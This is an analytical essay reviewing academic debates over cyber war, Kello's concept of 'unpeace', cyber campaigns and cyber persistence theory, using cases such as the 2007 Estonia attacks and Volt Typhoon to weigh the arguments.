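# Cyber Power Without Cyber War: Persistent Engagement, Cumulative Effects and the Reply to the Skeptics

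## What cyber-war skeptics claim and what their critics dispute

Cyber war is the idea that states could fight, and perhaps win, wars by attacking one another's computers. The phrase dates to 1993, when John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation wrote that "cyberwar is coming". They were thinking of armies losing their communications on the battlefield. According to Harknett and Smeets (2020), in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, the worry moved from armies to power grids and other systems that keep a society running in the mid-1990s, after the Oklahoma City bombing. It grew in 2007, when attackers flooded Estonian websites with so much traffic that they stopped working, and in 2008, when similar attacks hit Georgia while Russian troops invaded. It grew again in 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich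 uranium. By 2011 Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, was warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

From about 2012, a number of scholars argued in print that predictions of cyber war were mostly wrong. Critics have since replied that the skeptics were right about cyber war but focused on the wrong question. Neither side's argument depends on the prospect of a catastrophic surprise cyberattack.

### The skeptics' conclusions

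In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, Thomas Rid (2012) argued that an act of war must be violent or potentially lethal, instrumental (used to get something from the other side) and political. Rid found no known case that met all three conditions; Stuxnet, for instance, broke machinery but killed nobody. Rid therefore classed what people call cyber war as sabotage, espionage or subversion (undermining an established authority) with more sophisticated tools. John Stone disputes this, arguing that sabotage can be an act of war if it applies force to violent effect, even if nobody dies. But Rid's conclusion is mainly about what should be called war, and a reader can accept it and still worry a good deal about sabotage, espionage and subversion carried out by cyber means.

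Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, remarked in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that cyberattacks could make war obsolete without being war themselves, as long as they served the same purposes. He identified those purposes as coercion (hurting or threatening an opponent until it changes course) and conquest (seizing people or resources outright), and argued that the internet is a poor substitute for physical force in both. A coercer has to prove that the threat is real, but proving that a network has a vulnerability shows its owner what to fix. Gartzke called such capabilities "use and lose". Stealth aircraft, by contrast, stayed about as dangerous after the United States revealed them. Conquest fails because damage done over a network is mostly temporary. If Japan's bombs in 1941 could only have disabled American ships for hours, days or possibly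 weeks, Gartzke wrote, the raid would have brought on the same war and gained Japan almost nothing unless an invasion followed immediately. He concluded that cyberattacks are an accessory to armies and mostly help states whose armies are already strong.

Adam Liff, whom Harknett and Smeets quote, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He held that cyberwarfare serves a state's objectives cheaply only in very limited circumstances, and that no computer attack had indisputably coerced anyone. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined cyber disputes between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that the rivals rarely coerced each other and mostly showed restraint.

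These conclusions have held up fairly well. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many people expected a decisive "cyber blitz". Watcharaporn (2026) reports in *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* that most assessments since then have treated cyber operations as a supporting instrument that became less important once the shelling was under way.

### The terms of the dispute

Coercion means changing an opponent's choices by threatening or inflicting harm. A landlord who shuts off the heating until the tenant signs a worse lease is coercing the tenant, but the coercion fails if the tenant buys an electric heater and refuses to sign. Watcharaporn cites Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's list of what a coercer needs: a threat the target can understand, a believable ability to carry it out, and some reassurance that giving in will end the harm. Hackers who hide who they are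 have trouble with all of these. Gartzke, for example, asks how a target can "surrender to no one in particular."

Exploitation means using an opponent's weaknesses to gain something directly, without needing its consent or surrender. For example, a man who notices that the family next door has no password on its wireless network might cancel his own subscription and use theirs. He demands nothing from the family, which may never find out, and he keeps the benefit until somebody sets a password.

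Coercion and exploitation are ways of gaining at someone else's expense. Espionage and disruption are things an intruder does to a network, and each can be used to coerce or to exploit. Espionage means secretly collecting information that its owner wants to keep private. A restaurant owner who sends a friend to photograph a rival's supplier list is spying, and will probably exploit the result by calling the cheaper fishmonger. But if the photograph shows something embarrassing, it could also be used for blackmail, which is coercion.

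Disruption is stopping something from working, usually for a while. Someone who squirts glue into the restaurant's lock on a Saturday evening has disrupted it. A locksmith has the door open by Sunday, but Saturday's takings are lost. The culprit may want protection money, which would make this coercion too, or may own the restaurant across the street and want the customers. Stuxnet was closer to the second case, since it slowed Iran's enrichment program without Iran agreeing to anything. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Liff, though a skeptic, granted that Stuxnet pointed to a use for cyberattacks as brute force, where the damage is itself the goal.

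That leaves the threshold of armed attack, the level of harm at which a state may lawfully use force in self-defense. Ordinary law has a similar line. If a woman's neighbor moves the garden fence a few inches toward her house every spring, she may complain, sue or move it back, but she may not hit him unless he comes at her with a spade.

Many international lawyers draw the line for cyber operations by "scale and effects", the test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 handbook on how existing law applies to cyberspace. They ask whether the results compare with those of a conventional attack, considering factors such as how severe, immediate and direct the harm was. Malicious code that opened a dam's floodgates and drowned a town would probably cross it. As Watcharaporn notes, most of what states do to each other online falls below even the lower threshold for a "use of force" under international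 law. The political scientist Lucas Kello calls this condition "unpeace", which is more damaging than normal peace allows but short of war.

A state has good reasons to keep its cyber operations below the threshold of armed conflict. Harknett and Smeets point out that such operations give the victim no credible grounds for a military response, so the victim's superior army or nuclear arsenal matters much less. The harm is also harder to notice when it comes in small pieces over a long time.

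### The reply: coercion is the wrong test

Harknett and Smeets accept most of the skeptics' case. They agree that cyber operations "do not serve well as coercive instruments" and that current cyber activity is not war. They suggest that Gartzke's thesis may be "both correct and misplaced", because it is right about war and coercion, but states have other ways to gain on their rivals, and cyberspace is good for those.

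The critics' alternative is the cyber campaign, a series of coordinated operations meant to produce a cumulative strategic outcome. The outcome they have in mind is strategic advantage, a relative change in the distribution of power in favor of whoever runs the campaign. Similarly, a neighbor who moves his garden fence slightly each spring can take a good strip of someone else's lawn over twenty years without threatening or fighting anyone. An observer looking only for fights would miss the change.

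The choice of test also affects which states look dangerous. Harknett and Smeets observe that one could argue China is the most peaceful cyber power if only disruption and destruction count. They find few, if any, publicly reported Chinese attacks of that kind on foreign targets. Their main candidate is a flood of traffic against GitHub, an American site where programmers store code, and its motive was mostly censorship within China. If data theft also counts, China is one of the most active states online.

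This contradicts Gartzke less than the word "misplaced" suggests. Gartzke argued that cyberwar would remain an accessory to physical force unless someone found a way for cyberattacks to change the balance of power permanently. The critics are in effect saying that states may have found a way, largely through theft. *The Myth of Cyberwar* also discusses espionage, which Gartzke considered by far the most compelling case for the internet transforming political conflict. He still doubted that it would transform much, because someone has to work out what large volumes of stolen files mean, and acting on a secret tends to alert the people it was stolen from.

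Both sides accept that cyber operations seldom coerce, but they disagree about whether the gains from exploitation are large enough, and last long enough, to matter between states. *Making Sense of Cyberwar*, a short International Security policy brief based on Gartzke's article, frames the issue as whether attackers can "convert virtual harm into tangible benefits for themselves". Critics could accept that framing, but they expect attackers who persist to succeed, while skeptics expect success to be rare.

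### Behavior, effect and prescription

Skeptics and their critics often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that states conduct linked cyber operations below the threshold of armed attack to gain on their rivals. The second is that these operations shift power. The third is that states should therefore operate continuously in cyberspace.

The claim about behavior is the least controversial, and some skeptics would even have predicted it. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters in the journal *International Security*, Jon Lindsay argued that states find cyber means more useful for activities well short of war, such as espionage, blockade, piracy and protest, because those means are so bad at coercion and conquest. It is less clear how much of this activity is planned. A hundred break-ins might be one campaign, or they might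 be unrelated. Harknett and Smeets acknowledge that computers may simply have made theft and one-off disruption easier, and therefore more common.

The fact that states keep running cyber campaigns does not show that the campaigns work. Harknett and Smeets ask why so many states would go to this much trouble if it amounted to so little. The question is fair, but governments sometimes persist for decades with policies that don't work. Gartzke made a related point about terrorists who take up hacking, which is no more evidence that hacking works than poor people's fondness for lotteries is evidence of good odds. Harknett and Smeets themselves allow that a state could run campaigns with strategic intent and never gain the advantage it wanted. To establish a strategic effect, one would need to know how the thief used what it stole and how the two states would have compared without the theft.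 Lindsay objected on this point that espionage is only one of many inputs into a policy decision or an industrial result.

In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, Harknett and Smeets say they do not aim to evaluate policies, although they do conclude that governments must rethink how they protect the sources of national power. Cyber persistence theory, which Harknett developed with Michael Fischerkeller and Emily Goldman, goes further and holds that networked states must operate continuously to be secure. US Cyber Command, the military command responsible for cyber operations, has worked along these lines since 2018 under the name "persistent engagement".

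One can believe that rivals' campaigns shift power and still reject this advice, because better defenses might do more to limit the harm than constant operations inside rivals' networks. Whether such operations are the right response depends on their cost, their risks and whether they change adversaries' behavior, which evidence about the harm from past campaigns can't settle. The following sections therefore judge the three claims separately.

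## Kello's "unpeace": harm that is neither war nor peace

Kello starts from what the victim of a cyber operation suffers, whereas Harknett and Smeets focus mainly on what the attacker gains. In the fall 2013 issue of *International Security*, Kello and Gartzke published separate articles that reached nearly opposite conclusions. Kello (2013) argued in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* that cyberweapons were "expanding the range of possible harm" between war and peace, and that security scholars were wrong to neglect them. He developed this argument around the idea of unpeace in his 2017 book, *The Virtual Weapon and International Order*.

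### What counts as unpeace

An act of unpeace involves no direct violence or threat of it, so it is not war. It must also go beyond ordinary peacetime pressure, such as economic sanctions, the example Kello (2021) gives in *Cyber legalism*. He considers unpeace narrower than the "gray zone", the more common term for hostile acts between war and peace, because gray-zone acts can kill people. He also dislikes the term "hybrid war", because a situation with invading troops, as in Georgia in 2008, is simply war, and the word "war" is misleading when nobody is fighting.

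Kello thinks the division between war and peace hides the main danger. Large powers now have strong reason not to fight each other, since even a small armed clash could ruin them. They compete by other means, but their laws and military doctrines still focus on armed attack. A government that asks only whether an intrusion is an act of war will usually decide that it isn't, and then have little idea what to do next. Kello believes that deterrence has worked against real cyberwar, and he sees the problem as all hostile activity below that level, including North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony Pictures and Russia's release of stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016. He holds that the cumulative effects of such incidents did more political or economic damage than some isolated acts of conventional war.

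Supporting that last claim requires measurements, and Kello mostly offers examples and the alarmed statements of officials. Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist, made a similar complaint about the 2017 book in *An Uneasy Unpeace*. He wrote that its list of horrible "coulds", such as hackers taking down the entire US power grid, was long, but its list of horrible "haves" was short.

The boundary between unpeace and peace is also less clear than the one between unpeace and war. The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s did far more damage than almost any hack, so damage alone can't separate unpeace from peace. Elsewhere in *Cyber legalism* Kello describes peaceful competition as tolerable because "its aims are limited and its means are familiar". This fits his examples better, but it means that an act may count as unpeace partly because it is new, and states might get used to it.

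### Estonia in 2007

In early 2007 the Estonian government announced that it would move a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the center of Tallinn. Many Estonians associated the statue with occupation and deportation. Russia's foreign minister called its removal blasphemy. When work began on April 26, riots broke out, and one person died in them.

The attacks on Estonian websites started the next day. *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated research center in Riga, describes two waves. The first was crude and uncoordinated, and hit the sites of the president, parliament, police and news media. The second began on May 4, was much better organized, and also hit banks. The attackers used botnets, networks of infected computers that hackers control remotely. As many as two million machines took part. The traffic peaked on May 9, when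 Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany, and stopped abruptly on May 19. According to Estonian World's *Tallinn Manual*, as many as 58 sites were offline at once.

Officials didn't know what to call the cyberattacks on Estonia. The Baltic Times' *Cyber attacks still stinging Estonia* repeats a question that a Brussels official asked *The Economist*: if a missile strike on a communications center is an act of war, what is a cyberattack that disables the same building? Estonia's defense minister considered invoking Article 5, under which NATO members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The speaker of parliament compared the attacks to a nuclear explosion. According to a commentary quoted on the blog Schneier on Security, Estonia's leaders had "lost perspective" over a nuisance that the rest of the online world had put up with for years.

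Kello's category fits the case fairly well. The attackers had not injured anyone or blown anything up, so Article 5 was a poor fit, but "nuisance" understates three weeks of attacks on Estonia's banks and government. Eneken Tikk, an Estonian legal scholar who lived through the attacks, called herself "a veteran of the war that never happened" in the prologue to a 2019 essay in the journal Ethik und Militär. She suggested that plans for resilience might be more useful than the laws of war. One could agree with her without needing a third category between war and peace.

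How much harm the attacks did is uncertain. NATO StratCom COE mentions estimates in the billions of euros, which is hard to believe because Estonia's entire GDP that year was about €16 billion. The political results are clearer. If Moscow meant to weaken Estonia or the alliance, it got roughly the opposite. The statue stayed in the military cemetery where the government had moved it. According to the case study, the government's quick response, with foreign help, prevented widespread public distrust. NATO approved its first cyber defense policy in January 2008, and Estonia adopted a national strategy that May.

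Nobody has proved that Moscow directed the attacks, either. Estonia's foreign minister said some of the traffic came from computers in Russian government offices, but hackers may have hijacked those machines too. Russia denied involvement and refused to help the investigation. De Tomas Colatin's legal database entry, *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, attributes the attacks to a well-prepared group but not to the Kremlin.

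Kello has used the cyberattacks on Estonia to support two different points. In his 2014 exchange with Lindsay, he used them to show that people outside government could set off a diplomatic crisis between Russia and NATO. *Cyber legalism* treats them as part of a broad Russian effort to undermine confidence in NATO and the EU. Both could be true if Russia encouraged or tolerated the hackers, and Kello's 2017 book allows for degrees of state involvement. *Today's Revolution* (Eichensehr 2018) describes the book's scale, which runs from coordinated action down to "forbearance", where a state knows who the hackers are and decides not to punish them. Forbearance, however, would be weak evidence that Russia planned the attacks as part of a broader effort.

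### Why Western governments rarely punish unpeace

Kello calls the Western approach "cyber legalism", his term for relying on existing international law and norms to restrain rivals. He thinks it has failed because the law offers no firm basis for punishing acts short of war. Below the threshold of armed attack, a state may sometimes respond to another state's illegal act with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal.

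Kello describes strict conditions on countermeasures. The victim must first establish that the other state broke the law, which is often debatable when the intruder only copied or leaked files. It must give notice, which lets the target prepare. It can't direct countermeasures at private hackers or take them jointly with allies. It may use them to stop a continuing wrong or seek reparation, but not to deter future ones. Kello concludes that the law restricts the victim's response more tightly than it restricted the original attack.

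Russia and China accept that international law applies in cyberspace. Kello thinks this barely restricts them, because they read the law as forbidding little below the level of war. Western officials interpret it more broadly and follow that interpretation. After the Sony hack, the United States considered striking North Korean computers, but the attack might have crossed other countries' networks. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, recalled that "the lawyers went nuts". The United States sanctioned some North Korean generals instead.

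The Sony case supports Kello, but law can't explain the whole pattern. He recommends many punishments other than cyberattacks, including sanctions on whole industries or economies, a harder line in arms control talks with Russia, and stronger security guarantees for Taiwan. Western governments already regard such measures as lawful, and they imposed very broad sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. If they held back after the 2016 election interference, the likelier reasons are cost, disagreement among allies and fear of Russian retaliation, none of which a new doctrine would remove. Kello notes some of this himself. He describes the EU as "riven by internal division", and reports that prominent former officials warned against hitting back too hard after SolarWinds, a suspected Russian intrusion into more than a dozen US federal departments and agencies.

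### Punctuated deterrence

Kello's remedy is "punctuated deterrence". Classical deterrence threatens a response to each attack, but Kello would have the victim keep a record of hostile acts and punish a whole series for its combined effect, at a time and place of the victim's choosing. Similarly, a café owner whose regular customer steals a teaspoon at every visit would be overreacting if she called the police about one spoon, but after a year she could point to all the missing spoons and ban him for good.

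Four principles add detail to this approach. Under the "accretional principle," the victim treats sustained acts of unpeace as one campaign. "Virtual integrity" means protecting a country's information as seriously as its territory and physical infrastructure. "Issue linkage" lets the victim respond through trade or diplomacy, where it may be stronger than in cyberspace. "Declaratory credibility" means the victim says plainly in advance that it will punish a series of acts, and then does so.

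Kello contrasts the idea with persistent engagement, which aims to disrupt attacks at their source but not to penalize the attacker. US officials call part of that practice "defending forward", and Kello says his strategy would "punish backwards". He also thinks it would take fewer resources, since a state can concentrate its penalties in a few bursts. In *Striking Back* (2022), he suggests that willing countries could act together through NATO. Rosenfield, reviewing the book, reports that it also uses the name "collective punctuation".

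Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor, likes the policy but sees a legal problem with the delay. The law forbids purely punitive acts, and a state that strikes back months later will find it harder to claim that it was trying to make the offender comply. Kello answers in *Cyber legalism* that the law is so contested that a government would be breaking only "one's own interpretation of it". That would still worry a government that wants other states to adopt its interpretation.

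Delay may also weaken the deterrent. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper by Hurel and Mott from the London defense institute RUSI, recommends "swifter, timely and proportionate action" against intrusions below the threshold. An attacker punished a year later may not connect the punishment to the attack, or may plausibly pretend not to. Kello relies on clear statements to make the connection. But he also wants the victim to be free to set the threshold of combined harm as it wishes, to keep the adversary guessing, and it is hard to do both. He leaves it to future historians to decide whether such a policy would prevent more conflict than it risks.

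### Lindsay's objections and Kello's reply

Lindsay and Kello argued over the foundations of this position in 2014, three years before the book appeared. Lindsay accused Kello of technological determinism, the belief that a new weapon determines political outcomes. Kello's 2013 article had said that British commanders in 1914 failed to see that the torpedo boat had made their battle fleet obsolete. Lindsay answered that the torpedo boat itself became obsolete, because the navy fitted its ships with searchlights, small guns and thicker armor. Kello didn't defend his torpedo boat example, but he denied being a determinist and quoted his own statement that a weapon's owner and purpose matter more than its nature.

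Lindsay's best argument is that the ability to cause harm isn't the same as a reason to cause it. Box cutters are everywhere, he wrote, and they became deadly on September 11 because al-Qaeda wanted to kill people, but nobody needs a theory of box-cutter warfare. Kello replied that airliners killed those people, not knives, which is true but doesn't answer the argument. States had also harassed one another with blockades and sanctions long before 2007, and Lindsay observed that the suffering these caused usually produced little political influence. He complained that Kello never clearly said which acts between war and peace worried him most, or why computers made them worse. The later definition of unpeace answers part of the first complaint, but it doesn't show that the attacker gains anything.

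Kello's strongest argument is about accidental escalation rather than coercion. He conceded, for the sake of argument, that cyberattacks had killed nobody and worked poorly as coercion. But he wrote that a crisis could still start by accident if a state mistook spying for preparation for an attack, or if private hackers pushed a dispute further than either government wanted. Lindsay had argued that political interests tightly constrain how anyone uses cyber means. Kello's point is that a government's interests don't restrain hackers it doesn't control. This is a good reason to worry about escalation, though it does little to show whether patient states gain power.

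Kello was less convincing about the lack of catastrophes. When asked where all the major cyberattacks were, he asked where all the nuclear attacks were, since fear of retaliation might explain the lack of both. It might, but the destruction of two cities showed people what nuclear weapons do, and no cyberattack has provided comparable evidence. He also listed Estonia, Georgia, Stuxnet and Shamoon, a virus that disabled tens of thousands of computers at the world's largest oil company, as "an almost sequential accretion of harm". But different parties carried out these attacks against different victims, so the harms don't obviously add up to an advantage for anyone.

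### Does unpeace explain how power shifts?

The term "unpeace" mostly classifies acts. Kello says its main interpretive value is to emphasize that much cyber conflict lies above the threshold of peace as well as below that of war. This is useful to a government deciding whether to respond to a hack, but a hack can deserve a response without having changed the balance of power.

In *Cyber legalism*, Kello wrote that the methods of unpeace had become more relevant forces of change than war, which now mostly preserved the existing order. Less than a year later, Russia invaded Ukraine to change that order by force. Cyber operations played only a supporting role, and Rosenfield observes that Kello concedes the limits of virtual weapons against hard power only in the conclusion of *Striking Back*. The claim that unpeace had overtaken war as a force of change looks wrong, though unpeace may still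 matter a great deal between states that aren't fighting.

Harknett and Smeets prefer to speak of campaigns for a related reason. *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* cites Kello's book and presents the campaign as a different tool for assessing behavior from "grey space or unpeace". Those two terms describe how serious an act is. Harknett and Smeets want analysts to ask how separate acts connect, what the attacker intended by them and whether their effects accumulate. On this view, a theft that its victim never notices could matter a lot, even though it provokes no outrage.

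By 2021 the two positions had moved closer, since under Kello's accretional principle victims should also look for campaigns. The campaign idea is better suited to explaining a shift in power, because it involves an actor, a purpose and an outcome that can be checked. It also requires more evidence, so the 2007 attacks on Estonia would qualify only if they were shown to be part of a coordinated effort to gain a strategic advantage. The public record doesn't show that.

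## Cyber persistence theory: why states never stop operating

Kello's "unpeace" and Harknett and Smeets's campaigns both describe what states do to each other below the threshold of armed attack. Neither explains why states would have to do it all the time. According to cyber persistence theory, the technology leaves them little choice. The fullest version of the theory is in Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett's *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). Michael Fischerkeller works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that serves the US government. When the book came out, Emily Goldman was a strategist at Cyber Command and Richard Harknett was a professor at the University of Cincinnati.

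The theory and Cyber Command's practice developed together. General Paul Nakasone, who then led the command, wrote in the book's foreword that the three theorists were laying the foundation for persistent engagement by 2016. Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote one of their main papers for Cyber Command, under a project to support and develop that strategy. The theorists conclude that their sponsor should operate more, which is a reason to check each step of their argument, though it doesn't make the theory wrong.

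### From anarchy to interconnectedness

The model for the argument is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz began from the fact that no government stands above states, a condition he called anarchy. Each state therefore has to protect itself, which he called self-help. Since some states are much stronger than others, a state that wants to stay safe must offset its rivals' power, for instance by arming itself, or it may not survive. This holds even if no state is greedy or aggressive, because the situation pushes every state toward the same behavior.

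*Cyber Persistence Theory, Intelligence Contests and Strategic Competition* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2020) starts from interconnectedness instead of anarchy. Computer networks connect states, so each state is always within reach of every other state, and of criminals and hobbyists. This "constant contact", as Fischerkeller and Harknett call it, exists whether or not there is a crisis or a treaty.

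This contact exposes networked computers that are full of flaws, cheap to attack and constantly changing, and that hold or control much of what makes a country rich and powerful. The system as a whole is still hard to break. The theorists call it "macro-resilient", a term quoted in a Lowy Institute book review, and call its individual parts "micro-vulnerable". An intruder can therefore steal from thousands of machines without worrying that the internet he relies on will collapse.

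A state in this position must assume that somebody could be exploiting the sources of its power at any moment. If it waits for an attack, it may learn of the attack only after the loss. Fischerkeller and Harknett conclude that the state's only logical choice is to keep finding its own weaknesses before its rivals do and to keep exploiting its rivals' weaknesses. States in cyberspace must persist to protect their interests, much as Waltz's states must balance to survive.

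The theory's weakest step is the inference that because states are exposed, they must operate inside other people's networks. Anyone with a telephone is in constant contact with swindlers, but the usual advice is to hang up, which is a defensive response. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) similarly argue that if the problem is that cyberspace has no defensible borders, building fortifications is a more natural imperative than striking back.

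The theorists can answer that no fortification keeps out every capable intruder. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett's *Letter to the Editor* (2023) gives a better reason: operating against adversaries reveals their methods, which a government can share so that potential victims can protect themselves. This benefit is real, but it doesn't follow from the structure of the internet, and one would have to weigh it against how hard it would be to learn the same things in other ways.

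States that ignore the imperative to keep operating also face a milder penalty than in Waltz's theory, where a state that ignores a stronger neighbor's army may be conquered. By the theorists' own account, the United States relied on deterrence and restraint for years and steadily lost relative advantage, which may be serious but did not threaten its survival. Fischerkeller and Harknett allow that states can ignore the imperative and suffer for it, so a restrained state doesn't refute their theory. Supporting the theory, though, would require evidence that restraint caused the state's losses.

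The theorists recommend "initiative persistence". *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2021) defines it as a continuous effort to anticipate how others might exploit one's weaknesses while understanding how to exploit theirs. It covers very different activities. *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2020) praises the National Security Agency for telling Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows 10, which the company fixed in January 2020. It also praises Cyber Command's reported operation against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, to defend the 2018 midterm elections. Someone who thinks states should concentrate on defense could welcome the disclosure to Microsoft and still oppose the operation against the Russian organization.

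### Exploitation and the cyber fait accompli

If every state's networks are always vulnerable to some extent, a state that wants something from a rival can often just take it. The theory therefore predicts that exploitation will be much more common than coercion.

The theorists call such gains faits accomplis, a term borrowed from the study of territorial disputes. A fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact", is a limited gain that one side takes without asking, hoping the other will let it go rather than fight. Fischerkeller's example on land is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, and his example in cyberspace is China's theft of personnel data from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on US government employees. China didn't need American consent to gain this knowledge, and the United States couldn't take it back.

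Fischerkeller adapted the idea to computers. He dropped the requirement in older definitions that a fait accompli be quick, because intruders may take what they want over a long period. The security company Mandiant reported in 2013 that Chinese hackers stealing intellectual property had kept their access to victims' networks for an average of 356 days. A land grab usually exploits an unclear "red line", the point at which the defender has said it will respond, so clearer warnings might prevent it. A cyber fait accompli instead exploits flaws in the technology itself, which warnings don't fix.

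The definition has also broadened. In 2020 it required the victim to choose "to relent rather than escalate in retaliation". By 2022 a gain counted if the victim was unaware of it, or was unable or unwilling to respond. The newer version is better, since a victim that hasn't noticed a theft can't choose to relent, but it covers almost any successful intrusion. Perkovich (2022), in *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*, lists China's theft of aircraft designs, North Korea's cryptocurrency heists, Russia's use of stolen Democratic Party data and the destruction of Iranian centrifuges among the book's examples. The attackers made their gains in the same way, but we can't tell from the label how much any of those gains was worth.

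The theorists also expect a second kind of behavior, which they call direct cyber engagement, in which two sides compete for control of the same important piece of cyberspace and each responds to what the other is doing. A burglar who empties a house while the family is on holiday has achieved a fait accompli. If the family comes home early and fights him for control of the front door, that is closer to direct engagement. The book's examples include an American contest with the Islamic State's network administrators. Such contests are rare, presumably because most victims don't know that anyone has broken in. The book suggests that artificial intelligence could make them more common by giving defenders a better view of their networks.

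### Why deterrence is supposed to fail

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by threatening harm that would outweigh the expected gain. The theorists think it may work against cyberattacks as harmful as an armed attack, and they note that no state has yet launched such a cyberattack against the United States. They think deterrence fails against less harmful cyber operations.

One reason is that deterrence needs a clear line, but a clear line below the threshold of armed attack shows rivals exactly how much they can get away with. American officials long kept their line vague on purpose, which invited rivals to test it. Kenneth Rapuano, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in 2017 that he was struggling to define a threshold that wouldn't invite adversaries to "inch up close but short of it".

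A government would also have to know what to forbid. In April 2017, EternalBlue, a way of exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's software, became public. Within seven months attackers had used it in WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment; in NotPetya, which destroyed data while disguised as ransomware; in a program that targeted bank customers; and in another that secretly used other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Defenders could repair the flaw without predicting any of these uses, but Fischerkeller argues that no government could have foreseen them all and drawn a red line around each.

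The other main reason is that the penalties for hacking may never catch up with the gains. The United States has mostly answered hacks with sanctions, criminal charges and public blame. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite a study of targeted UN sanctions that found they changed a state's behavior only about 10 percent of the time. Sanctions also tend to weaken as the target finds ways around them, while the gains from repeated hacking add up. In their view, this makes cyberspace the opposite of the nuclear world, because states do better by taking the initiative than by holding back.

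The argument is stronger against past American policy than against deterrence in general. Mild penalties may have failed because they were mild. The theorists reply that harsher ones wouldn't be credible, since nobody expects the United States to bomb a country for stealing designs. But many penalties are harsher than an indictment and milder than bombing, such as the broad economic measures Kello proposes as punishment for a whole series of hacks.

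China's theft of commercial secrets is an awkward case for the theory. Healey and Snyder report that China drastically reduced it after sustained political pressure from the Obama administration. Some of the theft may only have become harder to detect, because Maschmeyer (2020), in *Persistent Engagement Neglects Secrecy at Its Peril*, sees signs that Chinese hackers became stealthier after a 2015 agreement with Washington. If even part of the drop was real, a threat short of force changed a major power's behavior below the threshold, at least for a while.

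### Agreed competition

In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) argue that rivals have settled into "agreed competition", a range of behavior whose lower limit is restraint and whose upper limit is harm equivalent to an armed attack. This is their answer to the worry that a more active posture would lead to escalation. Because the theory holds that restraint is punished, it might seem to predict that cyber conflict will keep getting worse until it becomes war.

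Fischerkeller and Harknett adapted the idea of a tacit agreement between states from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who used the term "agreed battle" for opponents who fight within limits they both observe. Two ice cream sellers who steal each other's spots and pull down each other's signs, but never throw a punch, have this kind of agreement even if they have never spoken.

The theorists name two incentives that keep states below the upper limit. First, campaigns short of armed conflict already bring worthwhile gains, so war would waste what is most useful about cyberspace. Second, crossing the limit would invite a military response, with much larger and less predictable risks. They note that the second incentive depends on the victim being able to work out who was responsible.

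The second incentive is a form of deterrence. The ice cream sellers don't hit each other partly because a punch would bring the police. Similarly, the upper limit of agreed competition depends on the threat of conventional force, and cyberspace doesn't produce it alone. The theorists can consistently accept this while rejecting deterrence as a guide to what happens below that limit.

Other explanations fit the same pattern. Maschmeyer argues that intruders keep the intensity low because they need secrecy. They can't force their way into a computer, so they must sneak in, and a victim who notices can often shut them out. Healey and Snyder suggest that the calm may just reflect an unusually long period without war between great powers, in which case it could end when that period does. Agreed competition predicts the low intensity of cyber conflict so far, but that doesn't favor it over these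 alternatives.

### Volt Typhoon: an alternative to war, or preparation for one?

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese hacking group that secretly gained access to the networks of private companies that run American infrastructure. A post on Dale Peterson's blog, *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure For Reconnaissance*, calls these intrusions a great example of a cyber fait accompli.

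Most of the definition fits. China acted unilaterally, since it made no demand and the companies took no part. It gained a position from which its hackers could study the networks and, if China ever wanted, attack the computers that control physical equipment. The book counts this as a gain because it makes security conditions more favorable to the attacker. Similarly, a neighbor who secretly copies your house key hasn't taken any furniture, but you are less safe because he can now get in.

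The gain was also limited, because causing a blackout takes much more than access. The United States did not know about the loss at first. After it found out, according to the blog post, it was unable or unwilling to respond. Statements and congressional hearings followed, but neither side acted as if the other had crossed a line. This is an outsider's judgment, and an outsider would not see a secret response. Removing the hackers from a company's network would not contradict this judgment, because that is ordinary defense.

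Retention is the part of the "accomplished fact" that fits cyber operations least well. China can keep a copy of a stolen aircraft design forever, but a victim who discovers an intrusion can cut off the intruder's access. Intruders therefore keep access only while they stay hidden or keep finding new ways in. A theory of persistence would predict this constant effort, but it also makes access less secure than the term "accomplished fact" implies.

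The purpose of Volt Typhoon's access is a bigger problem for the theory. Ward (2023), in a review also titled *Cyber Persistence Theory*, reports the book's view that conventional security depends on the presence of war and nuclear security on its absence, while cyber security lies in "the alternative to war". Volt Typhoon's access doesn't look like an alternative to war, because it would be useful mainly if a war broke out, or if fear of blackouts made Washington hesitate to join one, which would be coercion.

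In their 2020 paper, Fischerkeller and Harknett argued that states value targets that bring benefits today more than targets with future coercive value. North Korea's bank thefts fit this claim well, but China's access to infrastructure is nearly the opposite. Ward writes that, according to the book, planners who want to hold cyber targets at risk also misunderstand cyberspace, where seizing opportunities as they arise works better. Yet China appears to be patiently holding American infrastructure at risk.

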